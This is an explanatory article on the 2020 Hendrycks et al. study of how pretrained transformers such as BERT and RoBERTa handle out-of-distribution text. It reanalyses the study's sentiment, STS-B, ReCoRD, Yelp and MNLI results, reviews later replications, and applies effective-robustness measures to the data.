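# Pretrained Transformers and Out-of-Distribution Robustness: The 2020 Findings of Hendrycks and Colleagues and How They Have Held Up

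## Distribution shift and the models the 2020 study compared

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and its test data. Some shift is nearly unavoidable, because a dataset rarely covers everything users will later type and what people write about keeps changing. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured how much such shifts harm language models and whether the models' confidence drops when an input is unfamiliar. Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and his five co-authors were mainly interested in pretrained transformers, a family of neural networks that includes Google's BERT. They compared five of these with eight models of older kinds.

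### A film-review classifier on unfamiliar text

A developer building a sentiment classifier, a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative, might train it on SST-2, a set of short excerpts from critics' reviews. She might then use it on IMDb reviews, which amateurs write at full length. The sentences in SST-2 come from Rotten Tomatoes. For *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) hired crowd workers to rate the sentiment of each sentence and of the phrases inside it. SST-2 omits the neutral cases, leaving two labels. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* contains 50,000 IMDb reviews, half for training and half for testing.

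The subject is still films and the two labels still mean the same thing, but the texts differ greatly in length. *SSMBA* (Ng, Cho and Ghassemi, 2020), which used the same two datasets to test a way of generating extra training examples, reports an average input of 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) for SST-2 and 296 for IMDb. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) gives an average of 19 words for an SST-2 sentence. The figure in *SSMBA* is probably lower because it counts phrases as well.

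A long review can praise the actors, retell the plot and only then condemn the film. A classifier trained on single sentences has not been trained to weigh one part of a review against another. A classifier trained on long reviews is just as likely to have trouble with single sentences. Socher and colleagues point out that a classifier can do well on long documents by relying on a few strong words such as "awesome", but that this method fails on a single sentence where one negation cancels a string of compliments.

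In-distribution (ID) examples come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) examples come from a different one. The 2020 study writes IID, for "independent and identically distributed", where most later work writes ID. For the developer's classifier, held-out SST-2 sentences are ID and IMDb reviews are OOD. If she had trained on IMDb, the reverse would be true. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) formally define training data and ID test data as coming from a distribution P₀, and OOD data as coming from another distribution P₁. With X as the inputs and Y as the correct outputs, a covariate shift means that P₀(X) ≠ P₁(X), and a label shift means that P₀(Y) ≠ P₁(Y). Going from SST-2 to IMDb is mainly a covariate shift.

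Nobody can observe these distributions directly, so calling something OOD always involves some judgement. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022) gives this pair as an example, since SST-2 is OOD for IMDb by length but arguably ID by subject and task. That paper treats any two datasets as OOD for each other, to varying degrees. The 2020 study does something similar, so its "OOD" covers mild shifts as well as severe ones.

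### From word counts to pretrained transformers

The oldest kind of model in the comparison is the bag-of-words model, which represents a text by the words it contains and ignores their order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" look identical. It also cannot relate one word to another. If "superb" never occurs in the training data, its resemblance to "excellent" is no help. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) described this as a general feature of the systems of the time, which treated words as entries in a numbered list with no notion of similarity. Hendrycks and colleagues still had a reason to include such a crude model, since it cannot fit the fine detail of its training data and so might be stable when the data change. They ran it only on sentiment and sentence similarity because it did too badly on the other tasks.

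Word vectors address the similarity problem by giving each word a list of a few hundred numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes a version of Google's word2vec, which learns these vectors from a large body of unlabelled text. At each word, the algorithm tries to predict the words within a few positions of it. It scores each candidate neighbour by the dot product of two vectors, one for each word, and training raises the scores of pairs that occur together. The resulting vectors can be added and subtracted in meaningful ways. For example, "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" gives a vector closest to that of "Paris".

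Stanford NLP's *GloVe* produces similar vectors from counts of how often each pair of words occurs together across a whole corpus. It fits the vectors so that the dot product of any two matches the logarithm of their words' probability of co-occurring. Its largest version was trained on 840 billion tokens of web text.

Both methods give a word the same vector wherever it appears, and the contexts in which words appear are poor evidence of some differences in meaning. Kim found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" among the word2vec vectors was "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences. This is a serious problem for a sentiment classifier, although after further training on SST-2 the nearest neighbour became "terrible".

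A classifier also needs some way of turning a row of word vectors into one verdict, and the study tried three encoders, each with word2vec and with GloVe:

- averaging the vectors, which again throws away word order;
- an LSTM, a network that processes the words one after another and carries a running memory along;
- a ConvNet, which slides small filters over neighbouring words and keeps the strongest response of each filter. Kim used windows of three, four and five words.

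For reading comprehension, where a model has to find an answer in a passage, the study used DocQA, a more specialised system built on GloVe vectors.

A transformer instead recomputes each token's vector in every layer as a mixture of information from the other tokens in the input, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. A word's vector therefore changes with its surroundings. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained such a network in two stages, which are still called pretraining and fine-tuning.

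Pretraining uses large amounts of unlabelled text, before the model is trained on any particular task. For BERT, this text was about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random and trains the network to predict them from the words on both sides. It replaces most of the selected tokens with a mask marker, but replaces a tenth with a random word and leaves another tenth unchanged, so that the network does not depend on a marker that never appears in later use. BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text.

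Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. The developer adds a small output layer for the task's labels, such as positive and negative, then continues training, adjusting every parameter in the network. This takes less computation than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues reported that anyone starting from the pretrained model could reproduce each of their results in an hour or less on a single Google TPU, a specialised machine-learning processor.

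BERT comes in a Base size, with 110 million parameters in 12 layers, and a Large size, with 340 million in 24. The study tested both, along with three variants:

- RoBERTa is BERT with a better training recipe. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained the same design for longer, in bigger batches and on 160 gigabytes of text where BERT had 16, adding news and web pages; they also dropped the exercise with consecutive passages.
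- ALBERT is BERT with far fewer parameters. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, made all the layers share one set of parameters, shrank the table of token vectors, and had the network judge whether two consecutive passages were in the right order.
- DistilBERT is a smaller copy of BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, used distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The student has half of BERT's layers, is 40% smaller and 60% faster, and learned from the same corpus.

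ALBERT's parameter count can be a misleading guide to its speed. The largest version that Lan and colleagues tested has about 70% of BERT Large's parameters but processes training data at roughly a third of the speed, because its layers are much wider.

### Two kinds of pretraining

Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes call the older models "non-pretrained", which is true of bag-of-words but misleading for the rest, because word2vec and GloVe vectors are themselves trained on enormous unlabelled corpora. These vectors can also improve accuracy substantially. Kim's ConvNet scored 82.7% on SST-2 with random starting vectors, 86.8% with fixed word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of Google News, and 87.2% when training could adjust the word2vec vectors. The 2020 study puts GloVe's training data at roughly 840 billion tokens, far more than BERT's roughly 3 billion.

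The older models have no prior training in how words combine. The weights of an LSTM or a ConvNet start out random, so everything those networks learn about negation, emphasis or the structure of an argument has to come from the task's labelled examples. SST-2 has fewer than ten thousand full sentences, plus the phrases inside them. BERT begins fine-tuning with every layer already trained. Lan and colleagues describe this change in the field as a move from pretraining word embeddings (another name for word vectors) to pretraining the full network. The study therefore compares pretraining a whole network with pretraining only its word vectors, and it can't measure the benefit of pretraining as such.

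Transformers also differ from LSTMs and ConvNets in architecture, and the study includes no transformer trained from scratch, which would separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining. The older models are also at a disadvantage on sentence similarity, because they encode each sentence separately and then compare the results. BERT takes both sentences as a single input, so every word in one can influence the representation of every word in the other.

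### Why the answer was uncertain in early 2020

By 2020, large pretrained transformers were scoring close to human level on many language benchmarks, but nearly all of those benchmarks drew their test examples from the same source as their training examples. Research on image recognition had already shown that such scores guarantee little about performance on other kinds of data. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tested image classifiers on pictures with ordinary defects such as noise and blur. They found that robustness, relative to accuracy on clean images, barely changed between AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and the much more accurate ResNets of a few years later.

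*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports a milder test whose result is in some ways more worrying. The researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and the models' accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one.

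Language models had their own problem with shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but are not part of the task. The best-known case comes from textual entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build the datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each label. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and a worker contradicted it by writing that she was not taking money for them. Workers used negation in contradictions so often that "not" became a clue to the label. In the same paper, a classifier trained on the hypotheses alone performed well.

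An ordinary test set can't expose this, since the same kind of worker wrote it and left the same clues. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) concludes that such tests overestimate a model's ability. The worry was that BERT and similar models got part of their high scores from shortcuts that text from another source would probably not contain. There was also reason for optimism, because pretraining on larger and more varied data had made image classifiers more robust in earlier work that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. Nobody had checked systematically whether the same held for text across a range of tasks.

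### The study's definition of robustness and its findings

Hendrycks and colleagues split OOD robustness into two abilities. A robust model should generalize to OOD examples that have a correct label, so a classifier trained on SST-2 should also classify IMDb reviews correctly. It should also detect OOD examples that belong to none of its classes. If the same classifier receives a newsgroup post about motorcycles, neither "positive" nor "negative" is a sensible output, so it should give a low confidence score, which lets the surrounding system abstain or fall back on something more cautious. A model might have the first ability without the second, generalizing well to new kinds of review but still giving the motorcycle post a high confidence score.

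Hendrycks and colleagues also narrowed the question. They gave the models no chance to adapt to the new data before the test, because they wanted to measure robustness to unforeseen shifts. They also tested only natural shifts, between real bodies of text. They excluded adversarial examples, which researchers construct to make a model fail, on the grounds that these often have little to do with how models fail in ordinary use. That choice is defensible, but it means the results don't cover text designed to fool a model.

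On seven datasets for generalization, and a separate set of tests for detection, the study reported five findings:

- Pretrained transformers usually lose less performance than the older models when the test data shift.
- They are also better at detecting OOD inputs, a task on which many of the older models do worse than chance.
- Larger transformers are not necessarily more robust than smaller ones.
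- Distillation can reduce robustness, even where the distilled model looks fine on ID data.
- Pretraining on more diverse data can improve robustness. The evidence here is mostly that RoBERTa held up better than BERT Large, and those two models differ in more than their data.

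## The seven-dataset benchmark and what it showed about generalization

Hendrycks and colleagues measured generalization using pairs of text collections that share a task but come from different sources. They trained each model on one collection, then tested it on held-out examples from that collection and, without further training, on the other collection. They paired SST-2 with IMDb and split each of the other five datasets into parts using metadata, such as a restaurant's cuisine or the newspaper that ran an article.

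| Dataset | Task | What differs between training and test | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Label a film review positive or negative | Short excerpts from critics, or full reviews by amateurs | Accuracy |
| Yelp | Label a restaurant review positive or negative | Cuisine: American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese | Accuracy |
| Amazon | Predict a review's rating, from 1 to 5 stars | Product category: five kinds of clothing, plus music and movies | Accuracy |
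| STS-B | Rate how similar two sentences are in meaning | Source: two sets of captions, two sets of news sentences | Pearson correlation |
| ReCoRD | Answer a question about a news article | CNN or Daily Mail | Exact match |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | Genre: phone calls, letters or face-to-face conversations | Accuracy |

### The datasets, metrics and models

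In the film-review test, models are trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, and vice versa. The two training sets differ in size as well as style. Devlin and colleagues count 67,000 training examples in SST-2, while IMDb has 25,000. The four Yelp cuisines give twelve combinations of training and test data. Dish names change between cuisines, but the language of praise and complaint presumably changes much less. For Amazon, the researchers sampled 50,000 reviews from each of seven categories: clothes in general, women's clothing, men's clothing, baby clothing, shoes, music and movies.

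STS-B consists of sentence pairs that people rated from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning). Hendrycks and colleagues used four of its sources. Images contains picture captions, MSRvid contains video captions, and Headlines and MSRpar contain sentences from the news. The team tested only shifts within a genre, from one caption source to the other or from one news source to the other. The training sets are small, since each source supplies only some of the benchmark's 5,749 training pairs (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019, *Sentence-BERT*).

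The score on STS-B is the Pearson correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones. If xᵢ is the model's rating of pair i, yᵢ is the human rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

A Pearson correlation (r) of 1 means that the two sets of ratings lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The study multiplies r by 100. A model can put all the pairs in the right order and still lose points because its ratings follow a curve. Reimers and Gurevych advise against using Pearson correlation to compare systems on this kind of task and prefer Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order.

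ReCoRD's questions are automatically generated from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, whose premises come from ten genres of American English. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on the Telephone genre, which consists of transcribed phone calls from 1990 and 1991. They tested them on Face-to-Face, which contains transcripts of in-person conversations, and Letters, which contains fundraising letters for philanthropic causes.

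No table in the paper contains all thirteen models. The STS-B and film-review tables have ten models and the Yelp table has eleven. The ReCoRD table has five, of which only DocQA is an earlier model. The MNLI table has four models, all transformers, and the Amazon results cover only BERT Base. ALBERT appears only in a comparison of model sizes. So only the STS-B, film-review, ReCoRD and Yelp results can support the claim that transformers generalize better than earlier models.

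### A worked example: from picture captions to video captions

The most dramatic numbers in the study come from STS-B. One of the models, an LSTM built on word2vec vectors, was trained on Images, which consists of pairs of captions. It encodes the two captions in each pair as vectors u and v, and rates their similarity as the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|). Training adjusts the network so that this rating tracks the human ratings.

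The LSTM's correlation with human ratings falls from 75.7 on held-out Images pairs to 38.3 on MSRvid. The share of the variation in human ratings that a straight-line fit to the model's ratings would explain, which is the square of the correlation, falls from about 57% to about 15%. RoBERTa, trained on the same captions, scores 94.2 on Images and 94.3 on MSRvid.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the LSTM's decline as "over 35%". Its score fell 37.4 points on the correlation scale, about half of the original value, so if anything they understate the decline. RoBERTa's gain of 0.1 is too small to mean anything.

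MSRvid isn't a hard test, either. The same kind of LSTM scores 85.9 on it after training on MSRvid itself, 47.6 points higher than after training on photograph captions. For RoBERTa, which scores 94.9 after training on MSRvid, the difference is 0.6 points. The LSTM's failure is more striking because, to a human reader, captions for photographs and short videos are almost the same kind of text.

The pattern holds across the rest of STS-B, although the transformers' performance sometimes drops more. The table below shows four of the ten models.

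| Trained on → tested on | word2vec LSTM | GloVe ConvNet | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images → MSRvid | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 57.8 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| MSRvid → Images | 85.9 → 45.6 | 87.4 → 51.9 | 92.4 → 85.8 | 94.9 → 90.4 |
| Headlines → MSRpar | 66.2 → −1.9 | 69.6 → 10.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| MSRpar → Headlines | 46.7 → 10.3 | 46.2 → 30.6 | 78.8 → 73.0 | 86.8 → 83.9 |

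When models trained on Headlines are tested on MSRpar, the LSTM's ratings no longer correlate with the human ones, and the three transformers' scores fall by 16 to 25 points. Bag-of-words loses only 16.7 points, about the same as BERT Base, but it scored just 26.8 on Headlines and had little room to fall. This is one reason later researchers prefer to measure effective robustness, which takes a model's in-distribution score into account.

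### Did the transformers have an unfair advantage on STS-B?

Hendrycks and colleagues say only that their transformers follow the standard BERT fine-tuning procedure. In that procedure, as Devlin and colleagues describe it, the network reads both sentences together, which the earlier models could not do. The STS-B comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of pretraining more of the network from the effect of letting it compare the sentences directly.

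Reimers and Gurevych provide a way to estimate how much the second difference matters. Their Sentence-BERT is a BERT model that encodes each sentence separately, so the two vectors can be compared by cosine, like those of the earlier models. On the full STS benchmark, with no shift between training and test, encoding the sentences separately instead of reading them jointly changes the Spearman correlation only slightly, from 84.3 to 84.7 for the Base versions and from 85.6 to 84.5 for the Large versions.

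Joint encoding did better than separate encoding when the topic shifted. Reimers and Gurevych also used a dataset of 6,000 pairs of arguments from social-media debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. When all three topics appeared in both training and test data, the two methods again scored nearly the same, with Pearson correlations of 77.2 for joint and 76.6 for separate encoding in the Base versions. When Reimers and Gurevych trained on two topics and tested on the third, the scores were 58.5 and 52.3 for the Base versions and 62.0 and 53.8 for the Large versions. Their explanation is that a model that encodes both sentences together can compare them word by word, even on a new topic, whereas a model that encodes them separately has to place sentences about an untrained topic correctly in its vector space.

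Encoding the sentences separately therefore lowers scores very little on familiar text but by 6 to 8 points on unfamiliar text, which would widen the earlier models' gap. This effect is still much smaller than the difference in the 2020 results. Averaged over the four STS-B shifts, the earlier models lose between 33 and 46 points and the transformers between 6 and 11. The estimate of 6 to 8 points comes from another dataset and a pretrained network, and separate encoding might lower the scores of an LSTM with random starting weights more. But it seems unlikely to account for most of a difference of around 30 points.

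A possibly more serious problem is that part of the collapse on STS-B may reflect how the researchers trained the earlier models. Reimers and Gurevych report that averaging GloVe vectors and taking the cosine, with no training on sentence similarity, gives a Spearman correlation of 58.0 on the STS benchmark. In the 2020 study, the GloVe averaging model trained on Images scored 61.2 on Images and 6.1 on MSRvid. The first figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two, since it is a rank correlation over the whole benchmark and they are Pearson correlations within single sources. Even so, the figures suggest that training on one small source gained the model very little and ruined a method that worked tolerably well without training. A more careful training procedure, or none, might have made the earlier models look much more robust.

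### Film reviews and newspapers

Sentiment analysis examples contain only one text each, so no model can benefit from processing two texts jointly. This makes sentiment analysis the cleanest of the four comparisons, and the transformers still perform better, though by a smaller margin.

That margin depends on the direction of transfer. From SST-2 to IMDb, the earlier models lose between 3.8 and 9.5 points of accuracy, while RoBERTa loses 2.8, BERT Base 4.4 and BERT Large 5.3. The GloVe ConvNet's drop of 3.8 is smaller than that of either BERT model. From IMDb to SST-2, the earlier models lose between 6.1 and 26.3 points and the transformers between 3.4 and 4.3. The word2vec LSTM does worst, falling from 89.9% to 63.7% on a task where guessing gives about 50%. Some earlier models that nearly match BERT Base on IMDb fall well behind it on SST-2.

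The lopsidedness may be partly due to a difference in difficulty between the two test sets, and ReCoRD shows how misleading such a difference can be. The scores below are exact-match percentages.

| Model | CNN → CNN | CNN → Daily Mail | Daily Mail → Daily Mail | Daily Mail → CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA | 39.0 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 36.9 |
| DistilBERT | 45.0 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| BERT Base | 53.2 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 51.8 |
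| BERT Large | 67.2 | 59.8 | 61.2 | 65.5 |
| RoBERTa | 71.5 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.0 |

Most models trained on CNN do much worse on Daily Mail, probably because the Daily Mail questions are harder rather than because the models lack robustness. Models trained on Daily Mail do better on CNN, except for RoBERTa, which scores the same on both, and distribution shift can hardly explain why a model would do better on unfamiliar articles. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difference in difficulty, writing that performance is "closely tethered to the test dataset".

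There is a simple way to remove this effect. Write s(A, B) for the score of a model that trains on A and takes its test on B. The drops in the two directions add up to

[s(A, A) − s(A, B)] + [s(B, B) − s(B, A)],

which is the same as

[s(A, A) − s(B, A)] + [s(B, B) − s(A, B)].

In the second line, each bracket compares two models on the same test set, so the difficulty of the test set cancels out, leaving the performance lost by training on a different source. Dividing by two gives the average drop, and the same reasoning works for Yelp when the average covers all twelve combinations. Applying this to the drops in the 2020 tables gives the following figures, in points, where a minus sign means an average gain.

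| Model | STS-B | SST-2/IMDb | ReCoRD | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 38 | 7.2 | – | 2.5 |
| word2vec average | 37 | 10.7 | – | 2.4 |
| word2vec LSTM | 46 | 17.9 | – | 0.8 |
| word2vec ConvNet | 34 | 6.2 | – | 0.9 |
| GloVe average | 46 | 6.0 | – | 3.9 |
| GloVe LSTM | 37 | 8.4 | – | 1.3 |
| GloVe ConvNet | 33 | 7.4 | – | 0.7 |
| DocQA | – | – | 1.6 | – |
| DistilBERT | – | – | 1.5 | −0.6 |
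| BERT Base | 8 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| BERT Large | 11 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa | 6 | 3.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

The film-review result still holds. Every transformer loses less accuracy than every earlier model, although the gap between BERT Large (4.8) and averaged GloVe vectors (6.0) is small.

The ReCoRD result does not hold up. Training on a different newspaper from the one used for testing lowers DocQA's score by 1.6 points and the two BERT models' scores by 1.5 and 1.6. RoBERTa does slightly better on this measure, but its advantage over DocQA is only about two points. The transformers other than DistilBERT answer far more questions correctly than DocQA on both newspapers, but that isn't evidence that they handle a change of newspaper better. Hendrycks and colleagues put ReCoRD among the datasets with a noticeable drop, and nearly all of that drop seems to come from the difficulty of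 the Daily Mail questions.

### Datasets where hardly anything dropped

On Yelp, the average drop is between 0.7 and 0.9 points for the ConvNets, the word2vec LSTM, RoBERTa and both sizes of BERT. The paper's caption says that pretrained transformers are "typically the most robust" here, but by average drop this is true only of DistilBERT, whose accuracy rises slightly. The transformers are more accurate on unfamiliar cuisines, averaging 92.2% for RoBERTa against 89.4% for the GloVe ConvNet, but they have a similar lead on familiar ones.

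On Yelp, only the models that ignore word order (bag-of-words and the two averaging models) clearly lose performance, and they lose only 2 to 4 points. The drop is sometimes larger for individual combinations of training and test cuisines. When the training reviews are of Italian restaurants and the test reviews are of Chinese ones, the earlier models lose 5.8 points on average and the transformers lose about 2. This is the strongest support for the study's claim in the Yelp data, but it is only one of twelve combinations.

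Small differences in this table may also be noise. All but one of the Yelp accuracies are multiples of 0.2, as expected if each test set had 500 reviews. At that size, an accuracy of around 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than most of the average drops. None of the study's generalization tables has error bars, which also matters for STS-B because fine-tuning on small datasets can give different results from one run to the next. Devlin and colleagues found BERT Large unstable on some small datasets and kept the best of several runs.

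Accuracy on MNLI changes just as little. After training on Telephone, BERT Base scores 81.4% on Telephone, 82.3% on Letters and 80.8% on Face-to-Face. RoBERTa scores 89.6%, 90.0% and 89.4% on the same three. Hendrycks and colleagues take this to show that pretrained transformers can withstand various kinds of shift. But the table includes no earlier models, so it is just as possible that nearly any model could withstand this shift.

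The results of Williams and colleagues point that way. They had put only five of their ten genres in the training set, so that others could test models on "matched" genres (the same five) and "mismatched" ones (the other five). Their own three models, from before BERT, did about equally well on both:

- a model that sums word vectors scored 64.8% on matched genres and 64.5% on mismatched ones;
- an LSTM that reads in both directions scored 66.9% on each;
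- ESIM, which was close to the best entailment model of the time, scored 72.3% and 72.1%.

BERT Base scored 84.6% and 83.4% on the same two tests, according to Devlin and colleagues, so its gap was larger than that of any of the three. ESIM also scored highest on Letters (74.7%) and lowest on Face-to-Face (71.2%), with 72.2% on Telephone. It was trained on all five matched genres rather than on Telephone alone, so the experiments differ, but the similar pattern suggests that the variation in BERT's scores reflects the difficulty of each genre.

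The way Williams and colleagues built MNLI may explain why the shift has so little effect. The premises come from very different sources, but a single pool of 387 crowd workers wrote the hypotheses and checked labels, and both spoken genres used the same instructions. Shortcuts such as the word "not" in contradictions come from how people write hypotheses, so they probably work just as well in a new genre. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that OOD benchmarks like theirs can test a model's dependence on such shortcuts. A change of genre within MNLI therefore seems poorly suited to that test.

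The Amazon dataset contains the only shift in this group that BERT Base handles badly. Its accuracy holds up between men's, women's and baby clothing, but it struggles when trained on reviews of baby clothing and tested on reviews of music. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "extreme distribution shift" and say it is closer to domain adaptation, a separate problem in which a model also gets to learn about the new kind of text. The two categories are far apart, but the shift is still unforeseen, and the benchmark was supposed to measure robustness to unforeseen shifts. The figure includes no earlier models, so we can't tell whether they would have handled this shift better or worse than BERT.

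The study's film review results give good support to the claim that transformers generalize better. Its STS-B results give strong but contaminated support, and its Yelp and ReCoRD results give very little.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one appears to have rerun the full benchmark with the original thirteen models and published the results, although the paper links to a public code repository. The closest work is a series of papers from one group at Arizona State University, which used ten of the thirteen models and only the film reviews.

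Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, trained all ten models on SST-2 and tested them on SST-2 and IMDb. They published rankings and charts but no table of accuracies. The three transformers again ranked highest on IMDb, in the same order as in 2020: RoBERTa, BERT Large, BERT Base. On SST-2 their order was reversed, with BERT Base first and RoBERTa last of the three, whereas RoBERTa led by two points in the original study. So the re-run confirms that transformers beat the earlier models on unfamiliar reviews, but its training can't have matched the original very closely.

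Mishra and Arunkumar mainly wanted to know whether accuracy is the right way to rank models. They devised a score that gives more weight to test reviews unlike the training data and subtracts points for wrong answers. In the overall version of this score, the word2vec ConvNet moved to the top on IMDb, ahead of all three transformers. How seriously this challenges the 2020 finding depends on how the reviews are weighted. When they sorted the reviews into bands by difficulty and weighted whole bands instead, a transformer stayed in first place however many bands they used.

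Two related papers report their results mainly as charts. Within months of the original paper, Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2020) repeated its test of training models on SST-2 and testing them on IMDb in *Our Evaluation Metric Needs an Update to Encourage Generalization*. They thanked Hendrycks and his co-author Xiaoyuan Liu for their feedback. In *'Hardness' of Samples Need to be Quantified for a Reliable Evaluation System*, Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2022) trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2. They found that the transformers made more mistakes on SST-2 sentences that were less similar to the training reviews, a pattern the earlier models did not show on that dataset.

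In a fourth paper, *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) retrained the same ten models on SST-2 and on IMDb, varying the share of wrong labels in the training data. With 30% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 94% to 80% for the transformers and from 86% to 83% for the LSTMs. This is a real weakness, but despite the paper's title, it has no bearing on how the models handle unfamiliar test data, since the study never tested a model trained on one dataset on the other. The results without wrong labels offer a modest check on the original study. Accuracies ran from about 79% for averaged word vectors to 94% for RoBERTa, close to the 80% to 96% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported on SST-2.

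Other researchers have tested the same claims on different data. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), for example, proposes a new benchmark on the grounds that the shifts in earlier studies "commonly lack adequate challenges". Such work can show whether the 2020 conclusions hold more widely, but not whether the original numbers were right. The STS-B numbers, which include the largest differences in the study, still come only from the original runs.

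## Generalization gap and effective robustness

The 2020 study judged generalization mainly by the generalization gap, a model's ID score minus its OOD score. For a model f,

gap(f) = ID(f) − OOD(f).

A model with a smaller gap counts as more robust, but this measure ignores how accurate the model is. A model that guesses at random has a gap of about zero on every shift. The GloVe ConvNet counts as more robust than BERT Base because its accuracy drops less from SST-2 to IMDb (3.8 points, against 4.4). Yet BERT Base classifies 87.5% of the IMDb reviews correctly, against 81.0% for the ConvNet, which makes it the better choice for classifying unfamiliar reviews.

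Ranking models by OOD score alone has the opposite problem, since a model may do well on unfamiliar data only because it does well on all data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary classifiers. Under a shift, one falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points and the first lost 5, so Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust. They proposed comparing each model's OOD score with the score expected from its ID score.

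### Measuring robustness against a trend

Effective robustness is the difference between those two numbers:

effective robustness(f) = OOD(f) − b(ID(f)).

Here b(x) is the OOD score of a typical baseline model whose ID score is x. An effective robustness of 0 means the model does as well on OOD data as a typical baseline model with the same ID score, and a positive value means it does better. Setting b(x) = x and flipping the sign gives the generalization gap, which therefore assumes that a typical model scores as well on OOD data as on ID data.

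To find b, Taori and colleagues collected 204 image classifiers. Their baseline was the 78 models that had standard ImageNet training and no special measures for robustness. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy and fitted a line through the baseline models. The line fit almost perfectly on the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

They drew the line on rescaled axes, using the logit of each accuracy p in place of p itself:

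logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and logit(b(x)) = m · logit(x) + c,

where m and c are the fitted slope and intercept. Rescaling matters because equal steps in accuracy are not equally large improvements. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. A straight line on unscaled axes can also end up predicting accuracies above 100%. Some later papers use the probit instead, which is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function and has nearly the same effect.

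A model with high effective robustness isn't necessarily useful. Taori and colleagues tested networks hardened against adversarial examples on a task where small changes between neighbouring video frames often cause errors. These networks scored 6.7 points above the trend on average, but on the hardest frames they were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary networks they were based on. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a technique causes.

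The same method works on the film-review scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published. The last column of the table below comes from a line fitted to the logit-transformed scores of the seven earlier models.

| Model | SST-2 (ID) | IMDb (OOD) | Gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 6.8 | −1.5 |
| word2vec average | 81.4 | 76.4 | 5.0 | +0.4 |
| word2vec LSTM | 87.5 | 78.0 | 9.5 | −3.3 |
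| word2vec ConvNet | 85.3 | 81.0 | 4.4 | +1.7 |
| GloVe average | 80.3 | 74.5 | 5.8 | −0.7 |
| GloVe LSTM | 87.4 | 82.1 | 5.3 | +0.9 |
| GloVe ConvNet | 84.8 | 81.0 | 3.8 | +2.1 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 4.4 | +1.8 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | +0.6 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 2.8 | +2.5 |

All three transformers lie above the line, but so do the two ConvNets, by about as much. The line is also uncertain, because it is fitted to only seven models, explains only about 64% of the variation among them, and must be extrapolated well past the best of them to reach BERT. In this direction, the study's data provide little evidence that transformers are more robust than their SST-2 accuracy would suggest.

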